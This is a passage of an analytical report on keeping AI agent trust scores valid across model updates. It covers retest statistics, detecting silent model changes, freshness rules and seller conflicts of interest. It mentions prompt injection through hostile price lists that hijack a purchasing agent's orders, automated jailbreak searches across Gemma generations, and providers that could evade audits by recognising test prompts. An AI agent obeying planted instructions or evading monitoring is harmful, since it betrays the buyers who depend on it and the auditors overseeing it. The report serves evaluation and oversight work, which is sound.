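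Product changes can also lower an agent's quality while the model stays the same. For six weeks in spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights had not changed and that three product changes were to blame. In the first, according to The Decoder, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort after internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. The other two were a caching bug and an instruction to be less wordy, which hurt coding quality and lasted four days. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not at first reproduce the problems through internal use or its own evaluations. The complaints were about coding, not safety, but they show that a developer with full access to its own agent can miss a change that customers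 notice.

Changes to tools and permissions also alter what an agent can do. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) measured the effect of adding 1,000 harmless tools to an agent's pool of 300. The certified bounds on tool selection fell only from 0.19 to 0.17 in one test and from 0.22 to 0.19 in another. A new permission, such as paying suppliers without approval, can matter far more than those additions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that an adapter, a small set of added weights that adjusts a model, may look harmless by itself but gain wider authority once a developer loads it into a working agent.

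The effect of new safeguards depends on the model. *ASEval* (2026) tested two models before and after the agent platform OpenClaw was upgraded to isolate workspaces more tightly and mark tool outputs as untrusted. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failure rate on the first measure fell by 4.0 percentage points, but two of Qwen3.5-35B's failure rates rose, by 1.8 and 3.1 points. An issuer therefore can't raise the score of every agent that installs the upgrade by the same amount.

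Finally, a score can go out of date even if the agent doesn't change, because attackers improve. A score from January reflects the attacks the red team knew then, and one successful attack text published in March can make it wrong.

### How far behaviour moves between versions

A newer model can be easier to attack than its predecessor. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of four model families and had people rate the answers. Attack success rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell in the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which may explain part of the rise. The paper's summary percentages do not match its rates for individual models, so only the direction of each change is usable. All three researchers work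 at Appen, which sells AI data services.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) used an automated search to develop new attacks against each of four generations of Google's Gemma models. The attack success rate was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. Attacks succeeded more often against Gemma 3 than against Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 in all three repetitions, though three repetitions are too few for statistical significance. The models also differ in size, so the generation may not be the only cause.

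In Mitra's tests, attacks developed against the other generations succeeded only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time when replayed on Gemma 3. An evaluator who retested Gemma 3 with the attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 would have concluded that the new model was much safer, but a new search for attacks showed that it was more vulnerable. The model's weaknesses also changed between generations. Attacks seeking help with cybercrime succeeded 83% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2% on Gemma 4, but those seeking misinformation still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma 4.

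Some evidence suggests that behaviour is fairly stable within a model family. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that it varied less within families than between them. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%, and unnecessary refusals rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%. These are older models, and the prompts came from ToxiGen, a fixed set about toxic language, whereas Mitra's search adapted its attacks to each model. The two findings can both be true if models in a family respond similarly to ordinary prompts but differ in their resistance to a determined attacker.

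All three studies tested models without tools. The studies give an issuer good reason to retest a purchasing agent after a model change, but their percentages don't predict the retest's results.

### How much the old results still count

An issuer who has just learned of a new version usually has many results for the old one and few for the new one. Suppose the old version of the rival agent succeeded in 970 of 1,000 tasks, and the new version has succeeded in 18 of 20. The Beta estimate can combine the two if the issuer gives each old result a weight w between 0 and 1. With a uniform prior (α = β = 1), the estimated success rate is

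(1 + 970w + 18) / (2 + 1,000w + 20)

| Weight of each old result | Old tests count as | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 tests | 0.968 |
| 1/20 | 50 tests | 0.938 |
| 0 | No tests | 0.864 |

If the manufacturer requires 95%, the agent passes at full weight and fails at one twentieth. The cutoff is a weight just below one tenth. The new results are the same in every row, so the sale depends on which weight the issuer chooses.

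Giving the old version's results full weight is hard to defend. If the new version had failed all 20 tasks, the estimate would still be 0.950, and the manufacturer would buy an agent that had never worked in its current form. If the old results had a weight of one twentieth, the estimate would be 0.69.

Throwing the old results away is also a problem, because 20 tasks are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. An unchanged agent with a true success rate of 97% would fail at least two tasks in 20 about 12% of the time. Based on the new results alone, there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between 0.73 and 0.96, which could mean either a poor agent or a good one.

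The weight given to old results should depend on how similar the two versions are. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two successive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, abstaining, escalating to a person or authorising an action. If the two versions of the purchasing agent differ on one request in 1,000, the old results deserve more weight than if they differ on one in five. The measure misses changes within an outcome. If both versions authorise an order but the second orders the wrong part, the agent counts as unchanged. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness as well, and testing each update on both a fixed set of tasks and a new one.

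This discount is separate from the one for age. Yesterday's result on a version the developer has since replaced may be worth less than last year's result on the version still in use.

### How many runs a retest takes

Suppose the issuer wants to know whether an update lowered the success rate from 95% to 90%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size (80% power). The usual formula for the number of runs of each version is

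n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.90 and p̄ is their average, 0.925. The answer is about 435 runs of each version, or 870 in all. The 20 runs in the earlier example were nowhere near enough.

The number of runs needed grows quickly as the change gets smaller. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 8,200 runs of each version. In a security test, detecting a doubling of the attack success rate, from 1% to 2%, takes about 2,300 attempts on each version. Most buyers would want to know about such a doubling, but few issuers will pay for that many attempts after every update.

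Stored results can reduce the number of runs needed. If the old version's 95% comes from so many runs that the issuer can treat it as exact, about 185 runs of the new version are enough. But the tasks, attacks and judge must be the same as before, which is one more reason to keep a detailed evaluation history. An issuer that has changed its judge since the last test has to run the old version again, but the developer may have withdrawn it.

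The issuer can also run both versions on the same inputs and count how many decisions change. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, developed a test of this kind that doesn't require anyone to judge which decision was right and lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking a standard test after every result and stopping at a convenient moment would produce too many false assurances, so their test requires more evidence. If no decisions change, it takes 158 comparisons to show with 95% confidence that the update changes at most 5% of decisions, compared with 59 for a test whose length is fixed in advance.

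### Four ways to schedule a retest

The simplest schedule is to retest at fixed intervals. *Agent Trust Protocol (ATP)*, a minor specification for trust certificates, gives an example of a certificate that expires after 28 days. A fixed expiry date is easy to check, and it forces the issuer to try new attacks even when the agent hasn't changed. But the wordiness instruction that hurt Claude Code lasted only four days, so a monthly test could have missed it. Fixed intervals also waste money on stable agents, since monthly tests of 435 runs add up to 5,220 runs a year even if the agent never changes.

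An issuer can instead retest whenever the seller declares a change. *Recursive Governance* (2026) sets a strict version of this rule: when the supplier releases a new version of the underlying model, the operator suspends the agent at once and reinstates it only after it passes validation again, with no exceptions for agents in the top two risk tiers. Because a suspended agent earns nothing, the rule is expensive for sellers who update often. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes checks before release for changes to models, prompts, memory and tool policies, though it notes that these checks also delay useful updates. Neither rule catches a change that the seller doesn't know about or doesn't report. New attacks don't trigger a retest either, since nobody has changed the agent.

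The issuer can cover some of those gaps by monitoring the agent in live use and retesting it when its behaviour shifts. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* describes a two-stage version of this. A quick comparison checks whether the agent's search still finds the right tools for a fixed set of requests, and a full evaluation follows only if the difference exceeds a threshold.

Any sign of a model change has to stand out from the ordinary variation in an agent's output. Usama and Qadir found that grouping requests differently for processing changed the substance of 11% to 21% of open-ended chat answers from an otherwise identical model. An issuer watching the purchasing agent would do better to track its decisions, such as which supplier it picks and whether it asks for approval, than the wording of its messages.

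Live monitoring is worst at detecting rare attacks. Suppose one price list in 10,000 contains a hostile instruction and an update raises the attack success rate from 1% to 5%. Over a million price lists, the expected number of hijacked orders rises from one to five. The issuer would probably not notice until one of them proved very expensive. Monitoring also requires access to customers' traffic, which the manufacturer may not want to share with a marketplace that sells a competing product.

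Retesting by exposure bases the timing of retests on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a retest costs $2,000 and an unnoticed fault would spoil one more order in 100, at $500 per spoiled order. The expected loss is then $5 per order, which adds up to the price of the retest after 400 orders. An agent that places 400 orders a day should therefore be tested far more often than one that places 400 a year. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* uses similar reasoning to recommend stricter checks for agents with high-impact tools and looser ones for read-only assistants. The weaknesses are that an agent with few orders can go untested for a long time and that someone has to guess the size of an undiscovered fault.

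A sensible schedule for the purchasing agent would include a retest at every declared change of model, instructions or permissions, a quick daily check for undeclared changes, and an expiry date for the score, set sooner for agents that handle more money. The expiry date is mainly needed because of new attacks.

### Catching a change nobody announced

A seller may not know that its agent has changed, because the company that serves the model can alter it without notice. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting such a change as a statistical problem, in which a buyer pays for one model and can see only the answers. An auditor looks for evidence against the null hypothesis that the answers come from the advertised model. The alternatives include a smaller model of the same family and a model from another family.

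*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to detect changes in a model over time. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. The auditor sends the single letter "x" several times, asks for one token in reply, and averages the reported log probability of each candidate token. The auditor repeats this later. The test statistic S is the average absolute difference between the two sets of averages.

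Some difference is normal, because the numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same. To judge whether S is too large, the auditor pools all the replies, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recalculates S for each split. If hardly any random split produces an S as large as the original, the service has probably changed.

In tests on five small open models, this method detected changes as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. Chauvin and colleagues then watched 189 real services from 10 providers and flagged 37 suspected changes, about one for every 14 months of monitoring. They found none in OpenAI's 19 services. Thirty-four of the suspected changes were in models with openly published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable.

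The researchers could not confirm the changes. Two providers did not answer their questions, and two said they could not share details, though one, Nebius AI, added that it makes changes regularly. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and it works only where the provider reports log probabilities. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through the gateway OpenRouter reported them.

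Other tests need only the text of the answers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two or more next tokens. A tiny change to the model can shift how often each token appears, so the auditor tracks those frequencies. On a benchmark of small model changes, this method cost a thirtieth as much as the next best methods that see only the text. The researchers also tried it on 131 real services. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead sends the same ordinary prompts to every service and adds up the evidence until it is strong enough to report a change.

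A dishonest provider could recognise such test prompts and send them to the original model while giving customers a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore lists robustness to such providers as one requirement for a good test. Its method compares a service's answers with samples from the published weights, so it works only for open-weight models.

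Honest providers can also fail these tests. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that a new system prompt or a different sampling setting can look like a substituted model. This is a false alarm if the goal is to identify the model, but it is often a valid warning for a trust score, since new instructions can change what the agent does even when the model is the same.

Only some of this works on a finished agent. The manufacturer sees the purchasing agent's orders and messages, usually without log probabilities, and the agent's instructions and tools affect every answer. The manufacturer can still send the agent the same 50 dummy orders every week and check whether its decisions change. The rival's developer has an easier task because it calls the model directly, and it can monitor its supplier for a few cents a year.

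Version pinning, in which the developer asks the provider for one fixed version of a model instead of the newest one, reduces the need to detect model changes. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the model's identifier with every decision and replaying a set of recorded cases at each update. A score issuer could then match each test result to the version that produced it.

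However, a pin covers only the model. The three Claude Code faults were in the product around the model and did not affect Anthropic's API, so they would have affected a developer who built on Claude Code but not one who called the same model through the API with their own software. Customers also have to trust the provider to keep serving the pinned version. Chauvin and colleagues argue that users have had no practical way to verify this, and their method is meant to provide one.

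### A fresh score built on old tests

An automated relying party needs a simple rule for rejecting old scores. In the latest draft of AGTP-TRUST, from October 2026, Hood recommends a maximum age that depends on what the agent is about to do.

| Operation | Recommended maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Read-only query | 24 hours |
| Action with no effect outside the agent's task | 1 hour |
| Action that changes something outside, such as writing a record | 5 minutes |
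| Delegation with elevated authority | 1 minute |
| Purchase or other financial transaction | 30 seconds |

The limits are not binding, but anyone who implements the draft must document the limits they enforce. The issuer must sign the score together with the time it was calculated, so an agent cannot attach a new time to an old score. If a score has no time, a program must treat the agent as having no score.

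These limits work for evidence that arrives continuously. If the purchasing agent exceeds its permissions at noon and the issuer lowers its score a minute later, a gateway with a 30-second limit will soon stop accepting the old score. Even for such evidence, the 30-second limit is a poor match for the draft's recommendation that issuers refresh the scores of agents that make purchases at least every five minutes. An issuer that refreshes every five minutes will have a score under 30 seconds old only a tenth of the time.

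The limits protect much less against outdated test results, because the score's timestamp records when the issuer calculated it, not when anyone tested the agent. Suppose a red team tests the purchasing agent in March, the developer changes the model in June, and the issuer recalculates the score every 30 seconds from the March results. In July, a gateway about to approve a payment receives a score that is 20 seconds old and passes the freshness check, even though it is based on four-month-old tests of a different model.

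A version field would expose the mismatch, but the draft's score fields contain only the total, the time of calculation and the optional components. The draft has relying parties check the signature, range, time and issuer, but not whether the tested version is the one now running. The June draft of the wider protocol (Hood, 2026) lists the headers sent with each request and response, and none of them carries a model or agent version either.

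*Agent Trust Protocol (ATP)* handles this better because its certificates include the agent's version number. It also keeps agents on pre-release versions out of the top two tiers, whatever their score. But the developer normally chooses the version number, and may leave it unchanged when the model supplier updates the model or someone edits the instructions. A stronger record would list the model's identifier, a digital fingerprint of the instructions and tool list, and the date of the most recent test on that combination. A gateway could compare the identifier and fingerprint with those of the running agent and reject the score if either differed.

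### Rules for changes declared in advance

Regulators have faced a similar problem with products that keep changing after approval. The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. Usama and Qadir note that changes from the system's own learning are exempt if the developer set them out in the initial assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices describe future modifications in a predetermined change control plan, so that changes within the plan do not need a new submission.

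Under the EU rule, whether an unplanned change requires a full reassessment depends on the change's effects, so someone has to judge those effects first. The American plan depends on whether the change matches a description that the agency has already accepted, which is easier to check but only as good as the description. A spare-parts agent would not normally fall under either rule, but a score issuer could borrow from both by letting a seller declare that an update will affect only orders for electrical parts, and then limiting the retest to those orders.

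That would save money only if updates stayed within their declared limits, and Usama and Qadir found that they usually don't. They trained models on narrow updates, such as medical questions or a new policy, and compared decisions before and after. Only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell within the declared area. Overall accuracy hardly showed the problem because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. In the medical and legal updates to their two main models, 7% to 13% of decisions outside the declared area switched between right and wrong, but accuracy there moved by at most 1.3 points.

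A limit on total change would not solve this, because a useful update is supposed to change something. If m is the share of traffic in the declared area, and a and b are the shares of decisions that change inside and outside it, the total share that changes is

m × a + (1 − m) × b

In one of Usama and Qadir's policy updates, 8.9% of decisions fell inside the declared area, where the update was meant to change behavior, and 23.7% of those decisions changed. At least 2.1% of all decisions would therefore have changed even if the update had no effect outside that area. For this reason, Usama and Qadir test only the rate of change outside it. The developer must commit to the area before training, by publishing a digital fingerprint of its description, so that it cannot later redraw the area to include whatever changed.

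They also found that updates could pass if the developer additionally trained the new model to repeat the old model's decisions on other prompts in the format used in deployment. With this added training, a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons were enough to show that several kinds of update changed at most 5% of decisions outside the declared area. The experiments used mainly multiple-choice questions, and no update passed on open-ended chat. A purchasing agent lies between the two, because its choice of supplier is easy to compare but its negotiations are not. Even for supplier choices, a 5% limit would allow an update to change one in 20 of the orders it was not supposed to affect.

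### Who decides and who pays

Someone has to decide when a change is large enough to require a retest. The seller knows about most changes first, but it may prefer to call them small. An outside issuer has less reason to understate them, but it sees only the changes that the seller declares or that monitoring detects. In the manufacturer's case, the marketplace would decide, and it could classify updates to its own agent as minor and updates to the rival as major without breaking any written rule.

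Setting the threshold before the update leaves less room for this. The developers of Kicker fixed their conditions for adopting new instructions in advance, including a maximum risk in each category and a rule that risk could not exceed the current version's. Their procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt or repair the two risky edits. However, they set the threshold themselves. A marketplace that sets a threshold for its competitors should at least have to apply the same one to its own agent.

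Who pays for retests affects how often they happen. If the seller pays for 435 runs after each declared change, it has a reason to declare fewer changes or to bundle them into one large update that is harder to diagnose. If the issuer pays from its own budget, it will probably favour popular agents and leave the rest with old scores. Buyers have the strongest interest in an accurate result, but each would rather wait for another buyer to pay. A marketplace could avoid some of this by funding retests from a small levy on every sale, including sales of its own agent, since agents with more sales would then bring in more money for testing.

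The issuer could also remove the decision by marking a score as unconfirmed whenever the version changes, until a retest is complete. That would penalize a developer who fixes a security hole, because the agent would lose its score until the retest, while a competitor who left the same hole open would keep its score. A short test of the fix, with the full retest due a few weeks later, would remove most of that penalty.

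## The case for letting the seller score its own agents

A large part of the case for letting sellers score their own agents is that they usually know when an agent has changed, because they made the change, and they can test the new version the same afternoon. The case weakens when the seller also scores its competitors' agents.

### Knowledge, speed and secrecy

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues that internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply, and that outside assessors can complement their work but not replace it. The Forum is writing about frontier models, but its argument applies at least as well to agents for sale. The developer of a purchasing agent has its logs, hidden instructions and record of past faults, while an outsider who sees the agent order the wrong part has to guess which instruction or tool caused the error.

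Outside review is also slow. Salesforce, a business software company, tells partners who want to list products on its agent marketplace to expect one to two weeks for a paperwork check and three to four weeks for the first test (*How the AgentExchange Security Review Works*). A product that fails needs another two to three weeks of testing after the partner fixes it. A seller with automated tests can check each change before any customer receives it.

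Secrecy is a weaker argument for self-scoring. The Forum says that repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and that sharing these can expose sensitive information or trade secrets. With frontier models, the sensitive information may concern biological weapons, but for a purchasing agent, it is more ordinary material, such as customers' orders and the text of attacks that still work. A seller can protect that material by binding an outside tester to confidentiality, as companies routinely do with accountants.

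Sellers also say that their mistakes cost them money through refunds and lost customers. How much this restrains them depends on how much of the buyers' losses they bear. Suppose a faulty agent costs buyers an average of $5 per order, and the seller earns $2 per order but must cover 10% of those losses. The seller still makes $1.50 per order. Unless buyers found out and left, it would lose money only if it had to cover more than 40% of their losses.

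American officials have accepted part of this case. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) reports comments that self-assessment helps companies find risks and learn to manage them, and gives independent evaluators something to verify. The Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, wanted policymakers to encourage assessments by internal teams. Three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, objected that oversight based mainly on audits, especially audits by companies themselves or their contractors, tends to strengthen the largest firms. NTIA recommended a mix of internal and independent evaluation, and thought independent evaluation might be necessary for the riskiest systems.

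Article 43 of the EU AI Act lets providers of most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as tools for screening job applicants, assess their own compliance. The provider checks its quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act's requirements, with no outside assessor. Biometric systems are the main exception, since their providers can assess themselves only if they have applied recognised technical standards or specifications.

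The Act is a useful but limited precedent. A provider that uses the internal route declares that its product meets fixed legal requirements, and the authorities can later demand the documents behind that declaration. The provider does not grade its competitors or set the requirements, whereas a marketplace that publishes trust scores may do both. An agent that buys spare parts also would not normally count as high-risk under the Act.

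### Platforms that sell agents and vet those of others

Microsoft's Agent Store comes closest to the marketplace in the manufacturer's example. It opened in May 2025 and offers the company's own agents next to those of partners. Partners' agents must pass a validation process that includes two programmes, Publisher Attestation and Microsoft 365 Certification. Microsoft names no equivalent review for its own agents. It says they meet the same standards of security, compliance and data governance because it develops and maintains them.

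That may well be true, since a company of Microsoft's size has plenty of internal checks. But a buyer comparing the two agents gets a certificate for the partner's and an assurance for Microsoft's. The certification is also designed for outsiders. *Why Microsoft 365 Certified Apps and Agents Matter for IT Admins* (Mawani, 2025) describes it as a programme that evaluates third-party apps.

According to Microsoft, the publisher assesses its own app in Publisher Attestation and can usually finish within an hour. Certification demands much more evidence, including an independent audit and yearly penetration tests, in which testers try to break in. The vetting of partners is therefore also partly self-assessment.

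Microsoft also publishes numerical scores for both its own product and its rivals'. Its security service Defender for Cloud Apps rates cloud software, including generative AI tools, from 0 to 10, with 10 the best. Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores* explains that the score is a weighted average of four categories: general facts about the company, security, compliance and legal terms. In a demonstration in *Protect AI apps with Microsoft Defender* (Chapman, 2025), Microsoft Copilot appears in the same catalogue as competing AI apps. The demonstrator then sets a policy that blocks every generative AI app with a score of 6 or below.

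Using one formula for everyone is better practice than exempting Microsoft's own product. But the general category includes a company's founding year and popularity, which gives Microsoft an advantage over a startup with a safer product. The advantage may not have been intentional, because age and popularity are plausible signs of a stable supplier. The score also measures little about how an agent behaves under attack, as it mostly reflects certificates, policies and security features such as encryption.

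A platform can also shape a ranking by choosing which products enter it. Microsoft's leaderboards, which cover models but not agents, give priority to Azure Direct Models. Microsoft has evaluated the models that Azure sells directly, but says it has not evaluated others in its catalogue, including Anthropic's. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, which drew on the Financial Times, reported in June 2025 that the leaderboard was expected to influence what customers buy through Microsoft. One of its safety measures is an "attack success rate", which Microsoft calculates from plain harmful requests without any attack strategy. A buyer who mistook that number for a red-team result would badly misjudge an agent's exposure to hostile price lists.

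Salesforce launched AgentExchange with more than 200 partners as a marketplace for Agentforce, its own platform for building and running agents (Salesforce, 2025). Partners' products must pass a security review, and partners pay a fee for it unless the product is free. Salesforce's *Security Requirements for ISV Partners and AgentExchange Solutions* apply only to partners' applications, which its contracts define as non-Salesforce products, so the requirements don't cover Salesforce's own agents.

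Salesforce calls its review "black-box, time-limited" and warns partners that testers sometimes miss whole types of problem at first. Later versions of a product can inherit its approval, which is a problem with any score that stays in use after the tested version has changed. Salesforce does not guarantee the quality or security of the products it has reviewed, and leaves customers to evaluate them. The argument that a scorer suffers for its own mistakes is therefore weak when the scorer is reviewing someone else's agent.

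Google follows a similar pattern, describing its "Google Cloud Ready" label only as something that partners' agents earn. Thomas (2026) writes in *Enabling the agentic enterprise* that featured partner agents earn the label only after a four-step evaluation of basic functionality, accuracy, autonomous execution and enterprise standards. Google Cloud's *Browse agents with Agent Gallery* lists Google's own agents as ready to use, while users have to request partners' agents from an administrator.

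| Platform | Partners' or rivals' products | The platform's own products |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Store | Validation, including self-assessment and independent audit | Microsoft's assurance that they meet the same standards |
| Microsoft Defender catalogue | Score from 0 to 10 | Score from the same formula |
| Salesforce AgentExchange | Security review by Salesforce | Outside the partner requirements |
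| Google Agent Gallery | Four-step evaluation of featured agents | Ready to use, with no equivalent label described |

These platforms have reasons to pass their partners as well as to fail them. Thomas also tells partners that Google rewards its sales staff for working with them, and Salesforce needs a well-stocked marketplace to sell Agentforce. A platform that earns money from everyone's agents may be too lenient with all of them, and a buyer who looks only for favouritism would miss that.

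The argument from knowledge doesn't apply to rivals' agents either. A marketplace can read every log of its own purchasing agent but may have to test a competitor's from outside, as Salesforce does with its partners. Even an honest marketplace would then examine its own agent more thoroughly, which could bias the comparison in either direction. A thorough examination finds more faults but also gives the marketplace a chance to fix them before it publishes.

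### Raising a score without falsifying a result

Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, complains in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". She was speaking about AI systems in general, and she worried about biased evaluation and results that nobody can compare. A seller of agents can cause both problems even if every result it records is true.

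Weights are the easiest tool. Suppose the marketplace's agent scores 0.95 on task success, 0.60 on security and 0.90 on history, and the rival scores 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80.

| Weights for task success, security and history | Marketplace's agent | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.865 | 0.845 |
| One third each | 0.817 | 0.850 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.765 | 0.865 |

The marketplace's agent leads by 0.10 on task success and on history, and trails by 0.30 on security. Because the weights add up to 1, its overall lead is

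0.10 × (1 − w) − 0.30 × w = 0.10 − 0.40 × w

where w is the weight of security. Its agent comes first whenever security counts for less than 25%, however the marketplace divides the rest. It would have no trouble defending such a choice. *AgentAudit* gives its security component 8%, and RiskRubric's new version gives security 20%.

A seller can inflate an agent's score by choosing which test results to publish. Scores vary from run to run, and the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the agent's true success rate. If an agent completes 85% of its tasks and each run contains 200 tasks, the standard deviation is about 2.5 percentage points, so a seller who publishes only the best of ten runs will typically report about 89%. The result is accurately reported, but the extra four points are luck. With 2,000 tasks per run, the gain shrinks to about 1.2 points,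 so small tests deserve the most distrust.

A seller can also choose when to test. While the old score is still valid, the seller can delay the official retest after an update that makes the agent worse and order one promptly after an update that makes it better. Suppose each of six updates is equally likely to raise or lower the agent's true score by three points, and the seller orders a retest only when the agent has risen above its published score. After the sixth update, the published score will be about 4.6 points too high on average, although the agent's true score will, on average, be the same as at the start.

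The marketplace could also use all three methods in reverse to lower a competitor's score. For example, it could test the competitor only once, right after a faulty update.

### Holding the seller to its own plan

A marketplace could fix its weights before it sees any results, so that it can't adjust the formula afterwards. The protection is limited, because a seller generally knows its agent's weak spots long before the official test. A marketplace that expects a poor security result can set the weight for security at 20% in advance, without needing to change it later.

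Letting buyers set the weights addresses the problem more directly. Microsoft Defender starts with equal weights and lets customers set the importance of each factor or category anywhere from "ignored" to "very high". Few manufacturers will set weights for every product, so the marketplace could also publish the weight at which the ranking changes. For these two agents, it would only have to state that the rival ranks first if security gets more than a quarter of the total weight.

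Advance commitment works much better for the tests. If the seller announces that it will run 2,000 tasks once on the first of March and publish the outcome whatever it is, it can rehearse as often as it likes beforehand, because luck in a rehearsal doesn't carry over to a fresh run. A fixed date also prevents the seller from waiting for a good moment. To stop the seller from quietly announcing ten runs and reporting only one, the plan needs to be recorded somewhere the seller doesn't control, such as a public register, and a missing result should count as a failure.

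A seller could have its agents scored by a separate unit, away from the people who sell them. The Frontier Model Forum accepts a similar arrangement, in which internal assessors can carry out open-ended tests if they are sufficiently independent of the teams running the company's own assessments. The unit would keep the seller's main advantage, access to the logs, without daily pressure from the sales team. But its staff would still depend on the parent company for their budget and promotions, and it would take evidence to show whether common ownership shifts their verdicts. A buyer can at least ask whom the unit's head reports to, and whether the unit has ever scored the company's own agent below a competitor's.

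Publishing failures would supply some of that evidence. Under the Salesforce review, the partner receives a report on the problems found, but customers learn only that a product on the marketplace has passed, not how many attempts it took. A platform that published every attempt would also have to publish the amount of testing, because otherwise a seller that attacks its agent 10,000 times and finds 30 faults would look worse than one that attacks its agent 100 times and finds none. The platform could withhold the details of each successful attack until the developer has fixed the fault.

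Of the remedies, outside spot checks depend least on the seller's goodwill. Suppose an outsider repeats the 200-task test on the agent whose seller published the best of ten runs. The published score will probably be higher than the outsider's, but two unselected runs of the same agent also often differ by several points. If the outsider accepts a 5% risk of accusing an honest seller, one check will catch this seller only about a quarter of the time.

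Checking more agents makes selective reporting much easier to detect. An outsider who repeats the tests on 20 agents from the same seller, and averages the gaps between the published and repeated scores, will almost certainly detect a habit of publishing the best of ten scores. A modest programme of random checks is therefore a serious deterrent for a marketplace with many agents, but a weak one for a developer with a single product, unless the outsider pays for much larger tests. Random checks also cannot verify score components based on private records, such as an agent's history, unless the seller opens its logs.

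### When a seller poses as a neutral reviewer

General consumer law doesn't stop a company from praising its own product, but claiming to be a neutral judge of it can cause legal problems. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive trading, addresses such claims in its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The rule's section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Company-controlled review websites or entities* (2024), prohibits a business from materially misrepresenting that a website, organisation or entity it controls "provides independent reviews or opinions" about a category of products that includes its own.

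The section covers more than websites, and its wording doesn't limit it to household goods. FTC staff give the example of a company that makes up a seal programme and awards the seal to its own products. A trust score could fall under the section in the same way if a marketplace presented it as independent while selling one of the agents it scored.

Disclosure helps the seller only in some cases. According to FTC staff, a company that expressly claims independence can't make up for the false claim by disclosing its ownership elsewhere on the site. If the site only implies independence, a clear disclosure may be enough, depending on the overall impression. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) tells businesses that a site claiming to rate or rank products must clearly disclose if a manufacturer or seller of those products controls it.

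This section of the rule concerns false claims of independence, not unfair formulas. A marketplace that labels the number "our score" and states that it sells one of the agents would therefore probably comply, even if its weights favor its own product. The section also excludes consumer reviews, so an agent's reputation among its users falls under other parts of the rule. A rival that loses sales can't sue under the rule, because only the authorities can enforce it.

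Selective publication is a similar case. FTC staff say the rule does not forbid a company from using only its most positive consumer reviews in marketing, though doing so could be deceptive under the broader FTC Act. Publishing only the best of ten test runs raises much the same issue, and a seller who implied that the result was typical would have a weak defense under that Act.

European law addresses rankings more directly but covers fewer companies. Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act forbids "gatekeepers" from ranking their own products more favourably than similar products from others, and requires fair and transparent ranking conditions. Gatekeepers are very large platforms designated by the European Commission, and the duty covers only the services each designation names. Microsoft's 2023 designation named Windows and LinkedIn but not its office software. The Act defines ranking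 by the relative prominence of products, so a score that determines the order of a listing would probably count, but it is less clear whether a score shown beside each agent in an alphabetical list would.

Ordinary competition law can apply without any designation if the platform dominates its market. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for giving its own shopping comparison service better placement in search results than competing services, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The Court did not hold that a dominant company always breaks the law by favouring its own product. The judgment would pose little risk to a marketplace with a small share of agent sales.

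These rules work best when a person sees the ranking and the disclosure together. FTC staff already worry about readers who see only an average star rating. They warn that reviews by company insiders may be deceptive, even with proper disclosures, if they noticeably raise the average. The problem is worse for a gateway that reads only a trust score, because it never receives a notice posted on the marketplace's website. Hood's draft standard at least makes the gateway check who issued the score. The manufacturer could add a list of companies that sell agents and have its software refuse any score a seller issued for its own product.

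## The case for evaluators with no commercial tie to the seller

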